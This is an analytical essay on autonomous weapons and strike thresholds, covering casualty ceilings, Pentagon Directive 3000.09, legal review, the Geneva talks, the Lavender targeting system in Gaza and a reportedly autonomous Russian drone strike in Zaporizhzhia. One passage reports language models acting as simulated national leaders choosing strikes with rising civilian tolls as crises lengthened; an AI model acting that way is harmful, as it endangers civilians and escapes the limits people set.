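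The cut-off of 30 civilian deaths determined only who had to judge whether a strike was lawful. A strike on one sentry that would probably kill 29 civilians is below the cut-off, but a commander must still refuse it as disproportionate. A strike that would probably kill 40 might be lawful if the target were important enough. A programmer who treated "below 30" as permission to fire would remove the person who was supposed to make that judgement. An autonomous weapon could therefore use a casualty value only as a ceiling above which it must never fire.

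A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths has advantages over both models. In the Dutch framework, the permitted harm rises with the military advantage, so inflated advantage scores lead to more deaths. In the Australian one, a high score for force protection can offset almost anything. A fixed limit avoids both problems, and nobody has to convert lives into another unit to use it. But like both models, it handles small risks of large losses poorly, because it counts a 1% chance of a hundred deaths as one death.

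Even a ceiling of zero can have this problem. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that a value of zero means forces can hit the target with no chance of killing civilians, which is far stricter than an expected toll below one. If software rounded an expected 0.4 deaths down to zero, a thousand strikes that each appeared to comply would kill about 400 people.

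The ceiling is also only as good as the casualty estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the detailed method that American planners followed to make them. The Pentagon removed casualty cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, and Defense Daily later reported a debate about whether to restore them or adopt a measure without numbers. According to Defense Daily, confidence in the values had suffered because the military apparently did not check its estimates against actual deaths. Either of the two models would suffer just as badly from this failure of calibration. If strikes kill three times as many people as estimated on average, a limit of ten estimated deaths allows strikes that kill thirty people on average.

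Drinkall used a simulated casualty value to compare how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as national leaders in 90 invented crises. Newer models have since replaced these three. Across all three, the average value of the strikes they chose on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Drinkall assigned the expected deaths to each type of strike, so the figures reflect the models' choices, not real harm. But the laws of war don't let attackers accept more civilian deaths simply because a crisis has gone on longer, and a ceiling set beforehand would not have risen.

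### Whether lives and advantage share a scale

Critics can object that civilian harm and military advantage have no common scale, since a dead child is not a larger or smaller amount of the same thing as a captured hill or a destroyed gun. If they are right, dividing one by the other produces a meaningless number.

The philosopher Zając (2023) believes that autonomous weapons can comply with proportionality in many settings. He divides the judgement into estimating the harm, assessing the advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He thinks software can estimate the harm because that is mostly physics. He would also count indirect deaths, such as those that occur when a strike on a bridge damages a power plant and people can no longer call an ambulance. He concedes that advantage is harder to assess, because planners can often estimate roughly how many people an attack will kill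 but seldom how many it will save. He quotes a legal scholar's conclusion that there is "no matrix, no order, no formula" for resolving the dilemma.

The usual reply is that commanders already make these comparisons because the law requires them to. Zając describes an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. He tried to flush out the people in a building, failed, and fired missiles at it although he knew that a mother and child were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks an army should give the lives of its soldiers and of enemy civilians roughly equal weight. Zając reasons that if the two men would otherwise have died, Hurka's view would allow the captain's choice, but would not allow it if two mothers with two children each had been inside.

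This case is unusually simple because it weighs lives against lives. It also shows only that people can judge whether the military advantage of a particular attack justifies the civilian harm, while the Dutch formula requires an advantage of 100 to be exactly twice an advantage of 50. In the earlier example, the large bomb had an advantage of 100 and a harm of 10, and the small one had an advantage of 50 and a harm of 6. If other annotators agreed that the large bomb offered more but scored the small one's advantage at 70, the small bomb's ratio of harm to advantage would fall from 0.12 to 0.086. That is below the large bomb's 0.10, so the formula would now select the small bomb. Both sets of annotators rank the attacks' advantages in the same order, and no commander's experience could show which numbers were right.

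Zając's "price tag" approach needs fewer numbers. In a conventional war of attrition, people would decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable for each type of military equipment. A commander would have to say how many civilian deaths destroying a tank could justify, but would not have to score the tank's importance. That number still depends on the circumstances. Zając notes that a tank matters much more if it blocks the main route of an offensive, and much less if it has run out of fuel in a field. The allowances also add up, so allowing one death per tank across 500 tanks would allow 500 deaths. Journalists have reported allowances per target in Gaza as well.

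Some attacks will fall close to the limit whichever method people use. Zając explains that the law gives attackers the benefit of the doubt in these cases because courts presume that an accused person is innocent. Haque argues the opposite in ethics: soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. Haque's rule suits a machine better, because criminal courts give the benefit of the doubt to protect people from unjust punishment, and a weapon faces no punishment. If the limit is 0.10 and reasonable commanders' scores would put the ratio anywhere between 0.08 and 0.14, the weapon should hold fire.

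## Who sets the limits before a mission

Somebody has to choose numbers such as the limit of 0.10 or a strike threshold of 0.99. Lawyers review the weapon, officials approve it for certain uses, and commanders issue the rules of engagement. An officer then sends the weapon out with a type of target, an area and a time limit, and none of these people will see the lorry it fires at.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, assigns responsibilities for weapons from design to use, but excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons. Scharre led the group that drafted the first version in 2012 (Scharre, 2023). The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change or waive it.

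### From legal review to launch

Suppose the US Army wants to field the drone that watches a road and fires at army lorries once the posterior reaches 0.99. The 0.99 and the other limits would pass through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Government lawyers | The design, the intended use and test results | A modification needs another review |
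| Approval to develop, then to field | Three senior officials each time | Test plans, then test results, training and the legal review | A substantial change needs fresh approval |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and commanders | The law, the aims of the operation, intelligence | The orders, within hours |
| Mission limits | The commander who sends the drone | Recent intelligence about the area | Everything until launch, and less after it |
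| Stopping an attack | The drone or its operator | What the sensors detect | Whether the drone fires |

#### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. The article does not bind the United States, which never joined the protocol, but the directive still requires legal reviews. Any weapon that needs senior approval must also have a preliminary legal review before development.

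A lawyer can review a rifle without knowing where soldiers will carry it. The drone is harder to review because its behaviour depends on the prior that somebody loads that morning. The lawyers would have to review how the army chooses the prior, and they would need calibration results from each kind of terrain and weather in which the army plans to use the drone. A list of conditions would be more useful than a plain yes or no. The conditions might include a threshold no lower than 0.99, a traffic count less than ten days old, and no use in towns.

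The directive also requires a legal review when the army modifies a weapon, but leaves unclear what counts as a modification. If every new prior counts, lawyers will have to repeat the review whenever the traffic changes, but if none does, a unit can loosen the rule without any lawyer noticing. Lawyers could avoid both problems by approving a range for each number and treating any value outside it as a modification.

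#### Senior approval

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the drone before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. The three officials who approve fielding must first verify that testers assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures. They must also verify that a monitoring regime will detect changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use. If done properly, this monitoring would catch an outdated prior.

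The directive sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may hit the wrong target. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which need not mean the lowest possible risk. This is reasonable, because a drone that never fired would avoid all unintended engagements and also fail its mission. But someone still has to decide what level is acceptable, and the public may never learn that level or who chose it.

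Many weapons need no senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a target. The drone would therefore be semi-autonomous if an operator sent it after one convoy, and autonomous if its orders were to attack army lorries in general. A weapon with both modes needs approval, so the drone would have to be reviewed even if the army promised to use it mostly against convoys.

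Another exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. Patriot would apparently qualify, although it shot down crewed aircraft in 2003. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for a different job, such as using a gun that protects a base from incoming drones to seek out and attack lorries.

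It is hard to judge how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department still shares little information. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process for developers without adding major new limits.

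The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As written, the waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review, which would still apply during a war.

#### Changes after approval

A new version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Moving the drone from a desert road to one beside a refugee camp would surely require it. Lowering the drone's threshold from 0.99 to 0.94 might not, because the formula stays the same. Yet on a road where 5% of vehicles are military, the drone could then fire after two positive reports instead of three. A civilian vehicle is 20 times as likely to produce two false positives in two looks as three in three.

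Before fielding, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. One update can repair a fault in every drone, but an update could also lower every drone's threshold in an afternoon. The directive requires further testing after software changes to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features, so the army could protect the threshold by listing it as one of those features.

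Some Pentagon AI projects may lack the monitoring they need. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials working on ten such projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and some projects were at an early stage, so the answers do not prove that anyone breached Directive 3000.09.

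#### The orders and the commander's choices

The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the rules of engagement. But reviewers can check the weapon only against the rules they expect, since nobody has written the rules for the next war. Those rules might allow attacks only on lorries carrying ammunition, when the weapon's model can recognise a lorry but not its load. The commander would then have to do without the weapon or find a stricter limit that the weapon can apply.

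The commander also chooses the type of target, the area and the duration, and these can affect civilians as much as the threshold does. Suppose 400 civilian vehicles an hour use the road, and the drone fires at a vehicle only if all three reports on it are positive. Each civilian vehicle has a 1 in 8,000 chance of meeting that threshold. The expected number of civilian vehicles hit is 0.1 over two hours and 36 over 30 days, with the same drone and threshold. Extending the mission to five equally busy roads would multiply either figure by five.

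A general who sets one threshold for a whole war cannot adjust it for each road, and a lieutenant whose unit is losing people will be tempted to lower it. The general could set a minimum threshold that the lieutenant may raise but not lower.

After launch, the commander can shorten the mission or withdraw a type of target if the radio link works. If the link fails, the drone continues under the limits it had when contact was lost. Permissions that depend on fast-changing facts should therefore expire on their own. For example, if refugees could reach the road by evening, permission to fire should end in the afternoon unless somebody renews it.

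#### When the drone cannot stay within its limits

Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Suppose a drone's permission to attack ends at noon. At 11:58 it is tracking a lorry with a posterior of 0.97, and another look would take three minutes. The drone can give up the attack or, if the enemy isn't jamming the radio, request more time from the operator.

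A commander can set environmental limits, such as a ban on firing in fog. But the requirement helps only when the drone can detect that it is about to break a limit. If jamming has shifted its estimated position by two kilometres, it may fire outside the permitted area while its software calculates that it is inside. A drone can also stay within all these limits while relying on an outdated prior. And although the rule refers to what the commander *intended*, the software has only what somebody entered. If a commander knows about a wedding in the village but enters only the boundary of the area, the software has no instruction to avoid the wedding.

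The directive's glossary does not define "engagement" either, which leaves open whether ending one includes diverting a missile already in flight.

### The update due in September 2026

The Pentagon may soon replace the 2023 text, if it has not already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest update, and on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 requirements as current.

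The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and DefenseScoop reports that it reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a policy of keeping fielded systems "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability. The updated directive is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). This would help against a drone that ignored its orders, but an obedient drone would still follow an order to fire at 0.60.

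The Pentagon also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. It did not release the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes a new chapter that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

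The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and choosing a threshold the day before a mission could qualify. It does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that supposed requirement a myth. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department always keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may describe current practice.

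Congress could impose firmer limits than those in a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval does not make them law.

### What the Geneva talks agreed

Even a strict American directive would not bind any other army. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, its expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.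 In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations urged states to base a treaty on these elements and finish negotiating it within a year.

The conference ended early on 21 November, after an all-night session, with a weaker result. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that this was a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026 (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

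*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The talks were held under a convention that works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and according to the Red Cross, 163 states supported an October resolution there that called for negotiations. But if the main producers of these weapons refused to join a treaty, it would not cover most of the weapons.

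#### The Red Cross's proposed bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. It is concerned that attackers who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to comply with the law, especially the rules that protect civilians.

The scope of the ban depends on what "unpredictable" means. The user of any autonomous weapon, even a gun defending a ship, may not know what it will strike, or when or where, so the ban would need a narrower meaning or it would leave no autonomous weapons to restrict. With a well-calibrated model, testers could forecast that the drones would hit about 12 civilian vehicles for every 100,000 vehicles they examined, without knowing which 12. Artillery gunners likewise know roughly how widely their shells will scatter but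 not where each one will land. A sensible ban would depend on whether the forecast holds in the conditions where the army will use the weapon. A model that was well calibrated in clear air but wildly overconfident under cloud would be unpredictable in cloudy places.

The ban on targeting people would spare designers some of the hardest judgements, because a person can surrender or pick up a rifle within seconds. But the word "directly" could make the ban much narrower than it sounds. The drone selects lorries, so it might remain legal even though it kills their drivers. Another reason for a ban, according to the UN human rights office, is that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals.

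#### The case for relying on existing law

The United States has argued for years that existing law is sufficient. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks with any weapon. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a competent legal review should stop such weapons before they reach the battlefield. A new ban might also rule out a weapon that would hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

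The last point is serious, but it needs evidence that the weapon hits fewer civilians, and armies seldom publish any. The other arguments depend on each state reviewing its own weapons honestly, usually in secret. Because the law sets no number for how sure an attacker must be, one state could choose a threshold of 0.60 and another 0.999, and both could claim to comply. A new treaty would probably not set a number either, but it could require states to tell one another how they chose their thresholds and what error rates they found in tests, which existing law does not.

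### Whether a threshold chosen in advance is human control

Commanders have long controlled weapons through orders given in advance. An officer who tells a gun crew to fire on any boat that crosses a line has made a judgement about boats he will never see. The directive accepts something similar for homing missiles that lock on after launch. It counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the probability that only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's seeker activates. If that counts as human control, then on this argument so does choosing a threshold of 0.99 for a particular road on a particular morning.

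Unlike the drone, a gun crew can notice when an order does not fit the situation. If a boat full of children drifts across the line, most crews would hold their fire and call the officer. The drone's model has no category for a situation its designers never imagined, so it would still compare its posterior with 0.99.

Critics of autonomous weapons often want a person to approve each strike, but this may provide less control than it seems to. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified at the congressional hearing that Military Times covered, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems would spot a wrong recommendation in time. A commander who had two days, the test results and a lawyer to set the mission's limits probably has more influence over how many civilians die than an operator who has ten seconds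 and a figure of 0.997. However, only the operator has any chance of noticing that a particular lorry is full of wedding guests.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that, besides how autonomous a system is, policymakers should ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions are more useful than asking whether somebody pressed a button, and they apply equally to a threshold.

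Choosing a threshold in advance therefore seems to count as control only if the commander understands how it will affect the drone's strikes on that road, conditions stay close to what he expected, and somebody can still stop the drone. The first condition is easy to test. Before the mission, the commander could write down how many vehicles he expects the drone to hit and how many of those will be civilian. If he has no idea what to write, approving the threshold does not give him control. He has also misunderstood the threshold if he believes that 0.99 guarantees one mistake in every hundred strikes, because 0.99 is only the lowest posterior at which the drone may fire, and the actual error rate depends on calibration.

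The second condition favours short missions. A commander who sets limits at nine o'clock for a mission that ends at noon has just studied the road he is deciding about. In a 30-day mission, the traffic, the weather and the enemy's tactics will all change, and he will have delegated most of the judgement to a model that cannot detect when its assumptions are no longer true.

### Who answers when a correctly set rule kills civilians

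Even if the tests were sound, the traffic count was recent, and the right people approved the threshold, the drone could fire at a posterior of 0.997 and kill a family in a farmer's lorry. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because about one in every 308 such strikes will hit civilians even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

A criminal court would probably not convict anyone, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the commander was directing attacks at army lorries. He knew that a long campaign would almost certainly kill some civilians by mistake, but any general who sends nervous conscripts to guard checkpoints knows that too. A threshold adds a record of how much error somebody was willing to accept. The family's relatives can at least ask why that person chose 0.99 and not 0.999, whereas a frightened gunner could not have told them what threshold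 he was using.

Under the department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. That responsibility extends from engineers to generals, so each can blame someone else. NSPM-11 does not clearly solve this problem. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, it makes commanders personally accountable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance by AI, but the summary does not mention wrongful strikes.

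An investigation might also find that the rule was set incorrectly. The directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit, so there should be a log of the prior, the reports, the threshold and every change to them. If the log shows that the traffic count was five weeks old and that refugees had been using the road for three weeks, the commander probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. If testers left the results from foggy days out of their report, the commander may have relied on the report in good faith, and the testers should answer for the deaths.

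A commander's responsibility also grows as errors accumulate. If three of the first 100 strikes hit civilians, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of at least three such errors would be less than 1 in 200 if the true rate were 1 in 308. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I makes superiors answerable when they had reason to expect crimes by their subordinates and did not try to prevent them. That rule fits a drone badly because a machine cannot commit a crime. But a commander who keeps sending the drone decides on each new mission himself, so the duty to take precautions applies to him directly, and he can no longer rely on the original forecast.

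The commander will learn about the three strikes only if somebody counts them. Military Times reports that, besides the cuts to civilian-protection staff and records, a Pentagon inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that a senior committee on civilian harm had stopped meeting. A commander who never receives the figures can plausibly claim he had no reason to stop.

The family's relatives may have no claim to compensation either. Article 91 makes a state liable for violations by its armed forces, but an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a violation. Regulators approve vaccines knowing that they will seriously harm a very small number of people, and several countries compensate those people without making them prove fault. A state that accepts one wrongful strike in 308 could make the same commitment before the first mission, and it would then have to count the people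 its drones killed by mistake.

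## Lavender and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Commanders can change a threshold during a war, and a shortage of targets gives them a reason to lower it. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that commanders had done this in Gaza, where a system called Lavender scored people for suspected membership of armed groups. Israel rejects much of this account. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone's software could choose its own target, which Russia has not publicly confirmed (Outlook India, 2026).

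### What the officers said about Lavender

The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported the officers' claims in an April 2024 investigation, which AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. The six officers had all served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known militants and gave high ratings to people who resembled them. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 lists features that such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address.

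Officers approved the names Lavender flagged, separate software alerted them when a flagged man came home, and the air force bombed the house, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But the process had a score, a cut-off and a limit on civilian deaths, so people could loosen it in the same ways as a drone's strike rule.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that Lavender had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the journalists call B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. That check could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. The known mistakes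 included police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

B. also said that superiors shouted at his unit to produce more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number fluctuated, partly because the army kept changing who counted as a Hamas operative. Under the broader definitions, the system marked police and civil defence staff. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

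The army also raised the number of civilian deaths it permitted. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks it allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, where the limit had previously been zero. On several occasions, it approved killing more than 100 civilians to target a battalion or brigade commander. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, says in +972 Magazine's *PODCAST TRANSCRIPT* that the New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20. In a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald and based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems, the researcher Steven Feldstein said the army appeared to have relaxed its limits on civilian casualties.

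### The army's reply

The Israeli army denied that it had a kill list or used AI to decide who was a militant. It called its software "auxiliary tools" and said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. In a reply covered by Fortune (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Fortune could not verify the anonymous officers' accounts. The army also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (AI Incident Database, 2024), which reproduces a New Yorker article.

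The two sides disagree more about the human check than about the software. In footage of a 2023 lecture that the journalists obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, stressing that people made the final decisions. Whether he was describing Lavender or an earlier system, the army had software that scored people, and someone chose the cut-off.

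If analysts really examined every name afterwards, lowering the cut-off would have given them more work but need not have led to more wrongful strikes. If they checked only the target's sex, lowering it meant bombing people on weaker evidence. Outsiders have not been able to establish which happened. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the army used its digital tools, or how much other intelligence it combined with them, and the army had not answered the organisation's detailed questions by publication.

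### Why a 10% error rate is not reassuring

The Lieber Institute at West Point infers from the reported figures that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but the true number could be much higher.

One reason is that staff took their sample before the cut-off moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people are above the cut-off and 1,000 of them are civilians, an error rate of 10%. Officers then lower the cut-off and add 5,000 names with weaker evidence, of which 2,000 are civilians. The error rate is now 40% among the added names and 20% across the whole list, so an officer who still quotes 10% is using an outdated figure.

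Gaza's population makes the figure harder to believe for the longest list. One of Abraham's sources spoke of a suspected 40,000 militants among more than two million people. For only 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked to be errors, Lavender could have wrongly marked no more than about 1 in 600 non-militants. At 1 in 200, about 11,300 of the names would be wrong, or roughly 30%. Lavender may have achieved the lower rate, since it reportedly had access to mass surveillance data, but a sample of several hundred names from an earlier list would not prove it.

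It is also unclear what the staff counted as a correct answer. The investigation first describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", which also governed Gaza, but later treats the 10% as people who did not belong to the military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but is normally a civilian. If 15 of every 90 people whom the staff counted as correctly identified were clerks or rescue workers, the share of wrongful targets would rise from 10% to 25%.

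The reports also don't show that the rating was a calibrated probability. A score of 80 might mean only that someone resembled known militants more than most people did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model during operations. Without such a process, errors that officers discovered after a strike would not have improved the next day's scores.

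Schmitt and Schauss's formula lets the required certainty vary with the stakes of a strike, but even it does not justify lowering the cut-off when the list runs out. Bombing everyone else on the list does not change the stakes of striking the junior militant who remains, because he is no more dangerous than before.

### Wrong estimates and permissive limits

A lawful rule for bombing a man in his house would have to represent at least five things:

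- whether he currently belongs to an armed group's military wing or is directly participating in hostilities
- whether he is in the house when the bomb lands
- how many civilians are there with him
- what military advantage his death would bring
- whether another time, place or weapon would endanger fewer people

Lavender estimated only the first, and imperfectly. According to the investigation, separate software miscounted the people in each household, and on several occasions the army bombed a home when the target was not there, because nobody had checked in real time. One officer said the army bombed homes "as a first option" because militants were easier to find there. Another said it used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive guided ones. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army could have spared some families by waiting or by using a different weapon, so its choices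 raise a question under the duty of precaution even where the man was a lawful target.

On that account, misidentification probably caused fewer civilian deaths than the permissive limit did. Suppose 1,000 strikes each kill five civilians besides the target, well below the reported maximum, and 100 of the targets are also civilians. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians. Perfect identification would save 600 of them, the 100 misidentified men and the 500 people near them. The other 4,500 would still die, because the limit permits killing them alongside correctly identified militants.

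+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that classified Israeli records from May 2025 listed about 8,900 militants as killed. The 83% figure is evidence about the war's overall toll on civilians, not about how accurately Lavender identified militants. In the invented example with perfect identification, the strikes kill 900 militants and 4,500 civilians, so 83% of the dead are civilians even though no target is misidentified. The real total also includes people killed in ground fighting and in attacks that had nothing to do with Lavender.

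Whether the limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths was unlawful depends partly on the military advantage expected from killing each militant. The limit is hard to defend given that one source called the junior militants "garbage targets" and another called them unimportant people. Because it applied to every junior militant, it could not account for what a particular man was doing. Commanders could still have treated it as a ceiling and judged each strike below it, but the sources describe something closer to standing permission to kill up to that number.

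### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The regional governor first reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published seven weeks after the strike and based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team.

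The drone was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft. According to the Ukrainians, operators had sent it towards the petrol station, and its software was to choose the exact target, probably a propane tank. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that on the way it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

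#### What the wreckage supports

Investigators found a camera and a small Nvidia computer in the Molniya drones they examined, but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read stored images of the terrain and code that they said listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

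These findings do not all support the same conclusion. A drone that flies to a fixed point, as many missiles do, also needs no radio link once it is in the air. The evidence can be compared under three explanations:

| Evidence | A pilot steered it by radio | It flew to a fixed point | It could choose its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Very unlikely | Expected | Expected |
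| Camera and stored images of terrain | Possible | Expected, if it navigated by sight | Expected |
| Code listing kinds of object to attack | Possible, as an aid to the pilot | Unlikely | Expected |
| Crash into a building on the way | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The missing antenna is therefore strong evidence against a pilot, but it does little to distinguish the other two explanations. The Insider rightly calls it one indication of autonomy. The code matters most, but outsiders have not been able to examine it independently. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* uses similar evidence about another Russian drone, the V2U, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That report also has evidence of how the V2U behaved in flight.

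Some of the evidence has support from outside the Ukrainian government, since the reporters saw and photographed the computers in two wrecked drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Even if its code matched, the code would show what the drone could do but not whether it had already chosen a target when it hit the wall. There is also no proof that propane tanks were the intended target that day. The reports mention no probability threshold, so there is no evidence that the drone ran anything like a Bayesian strike rule.

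Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a fully autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports only that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both claims are limited to Russian weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

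#### What a lawful rule would have needed

If the Ukrainian account is right, the software may have correctly recognised a propane tank. But a petrol station is normally a civilian object, and the software could not determine from the tank's shape whether this station was fuelling army vehicles or what destroying it would achieve.

People appear to have made the most important decision, which was to attack petrol stations. On the day of the strike, the governor said Russian forces had been attacking the city's petrol stations since morning, according to *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. The Ukrainian fuel company Ukrnafta (2026) says Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year. Even if the Russians had reason to think this station supplied troops, they should have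 weighed that against the risk to customers, staff and neighbours, which exploding propane would increase. A drone following a rule to find the tanks, without estimating who was near them, would head for one of the most dangerous places to hit.

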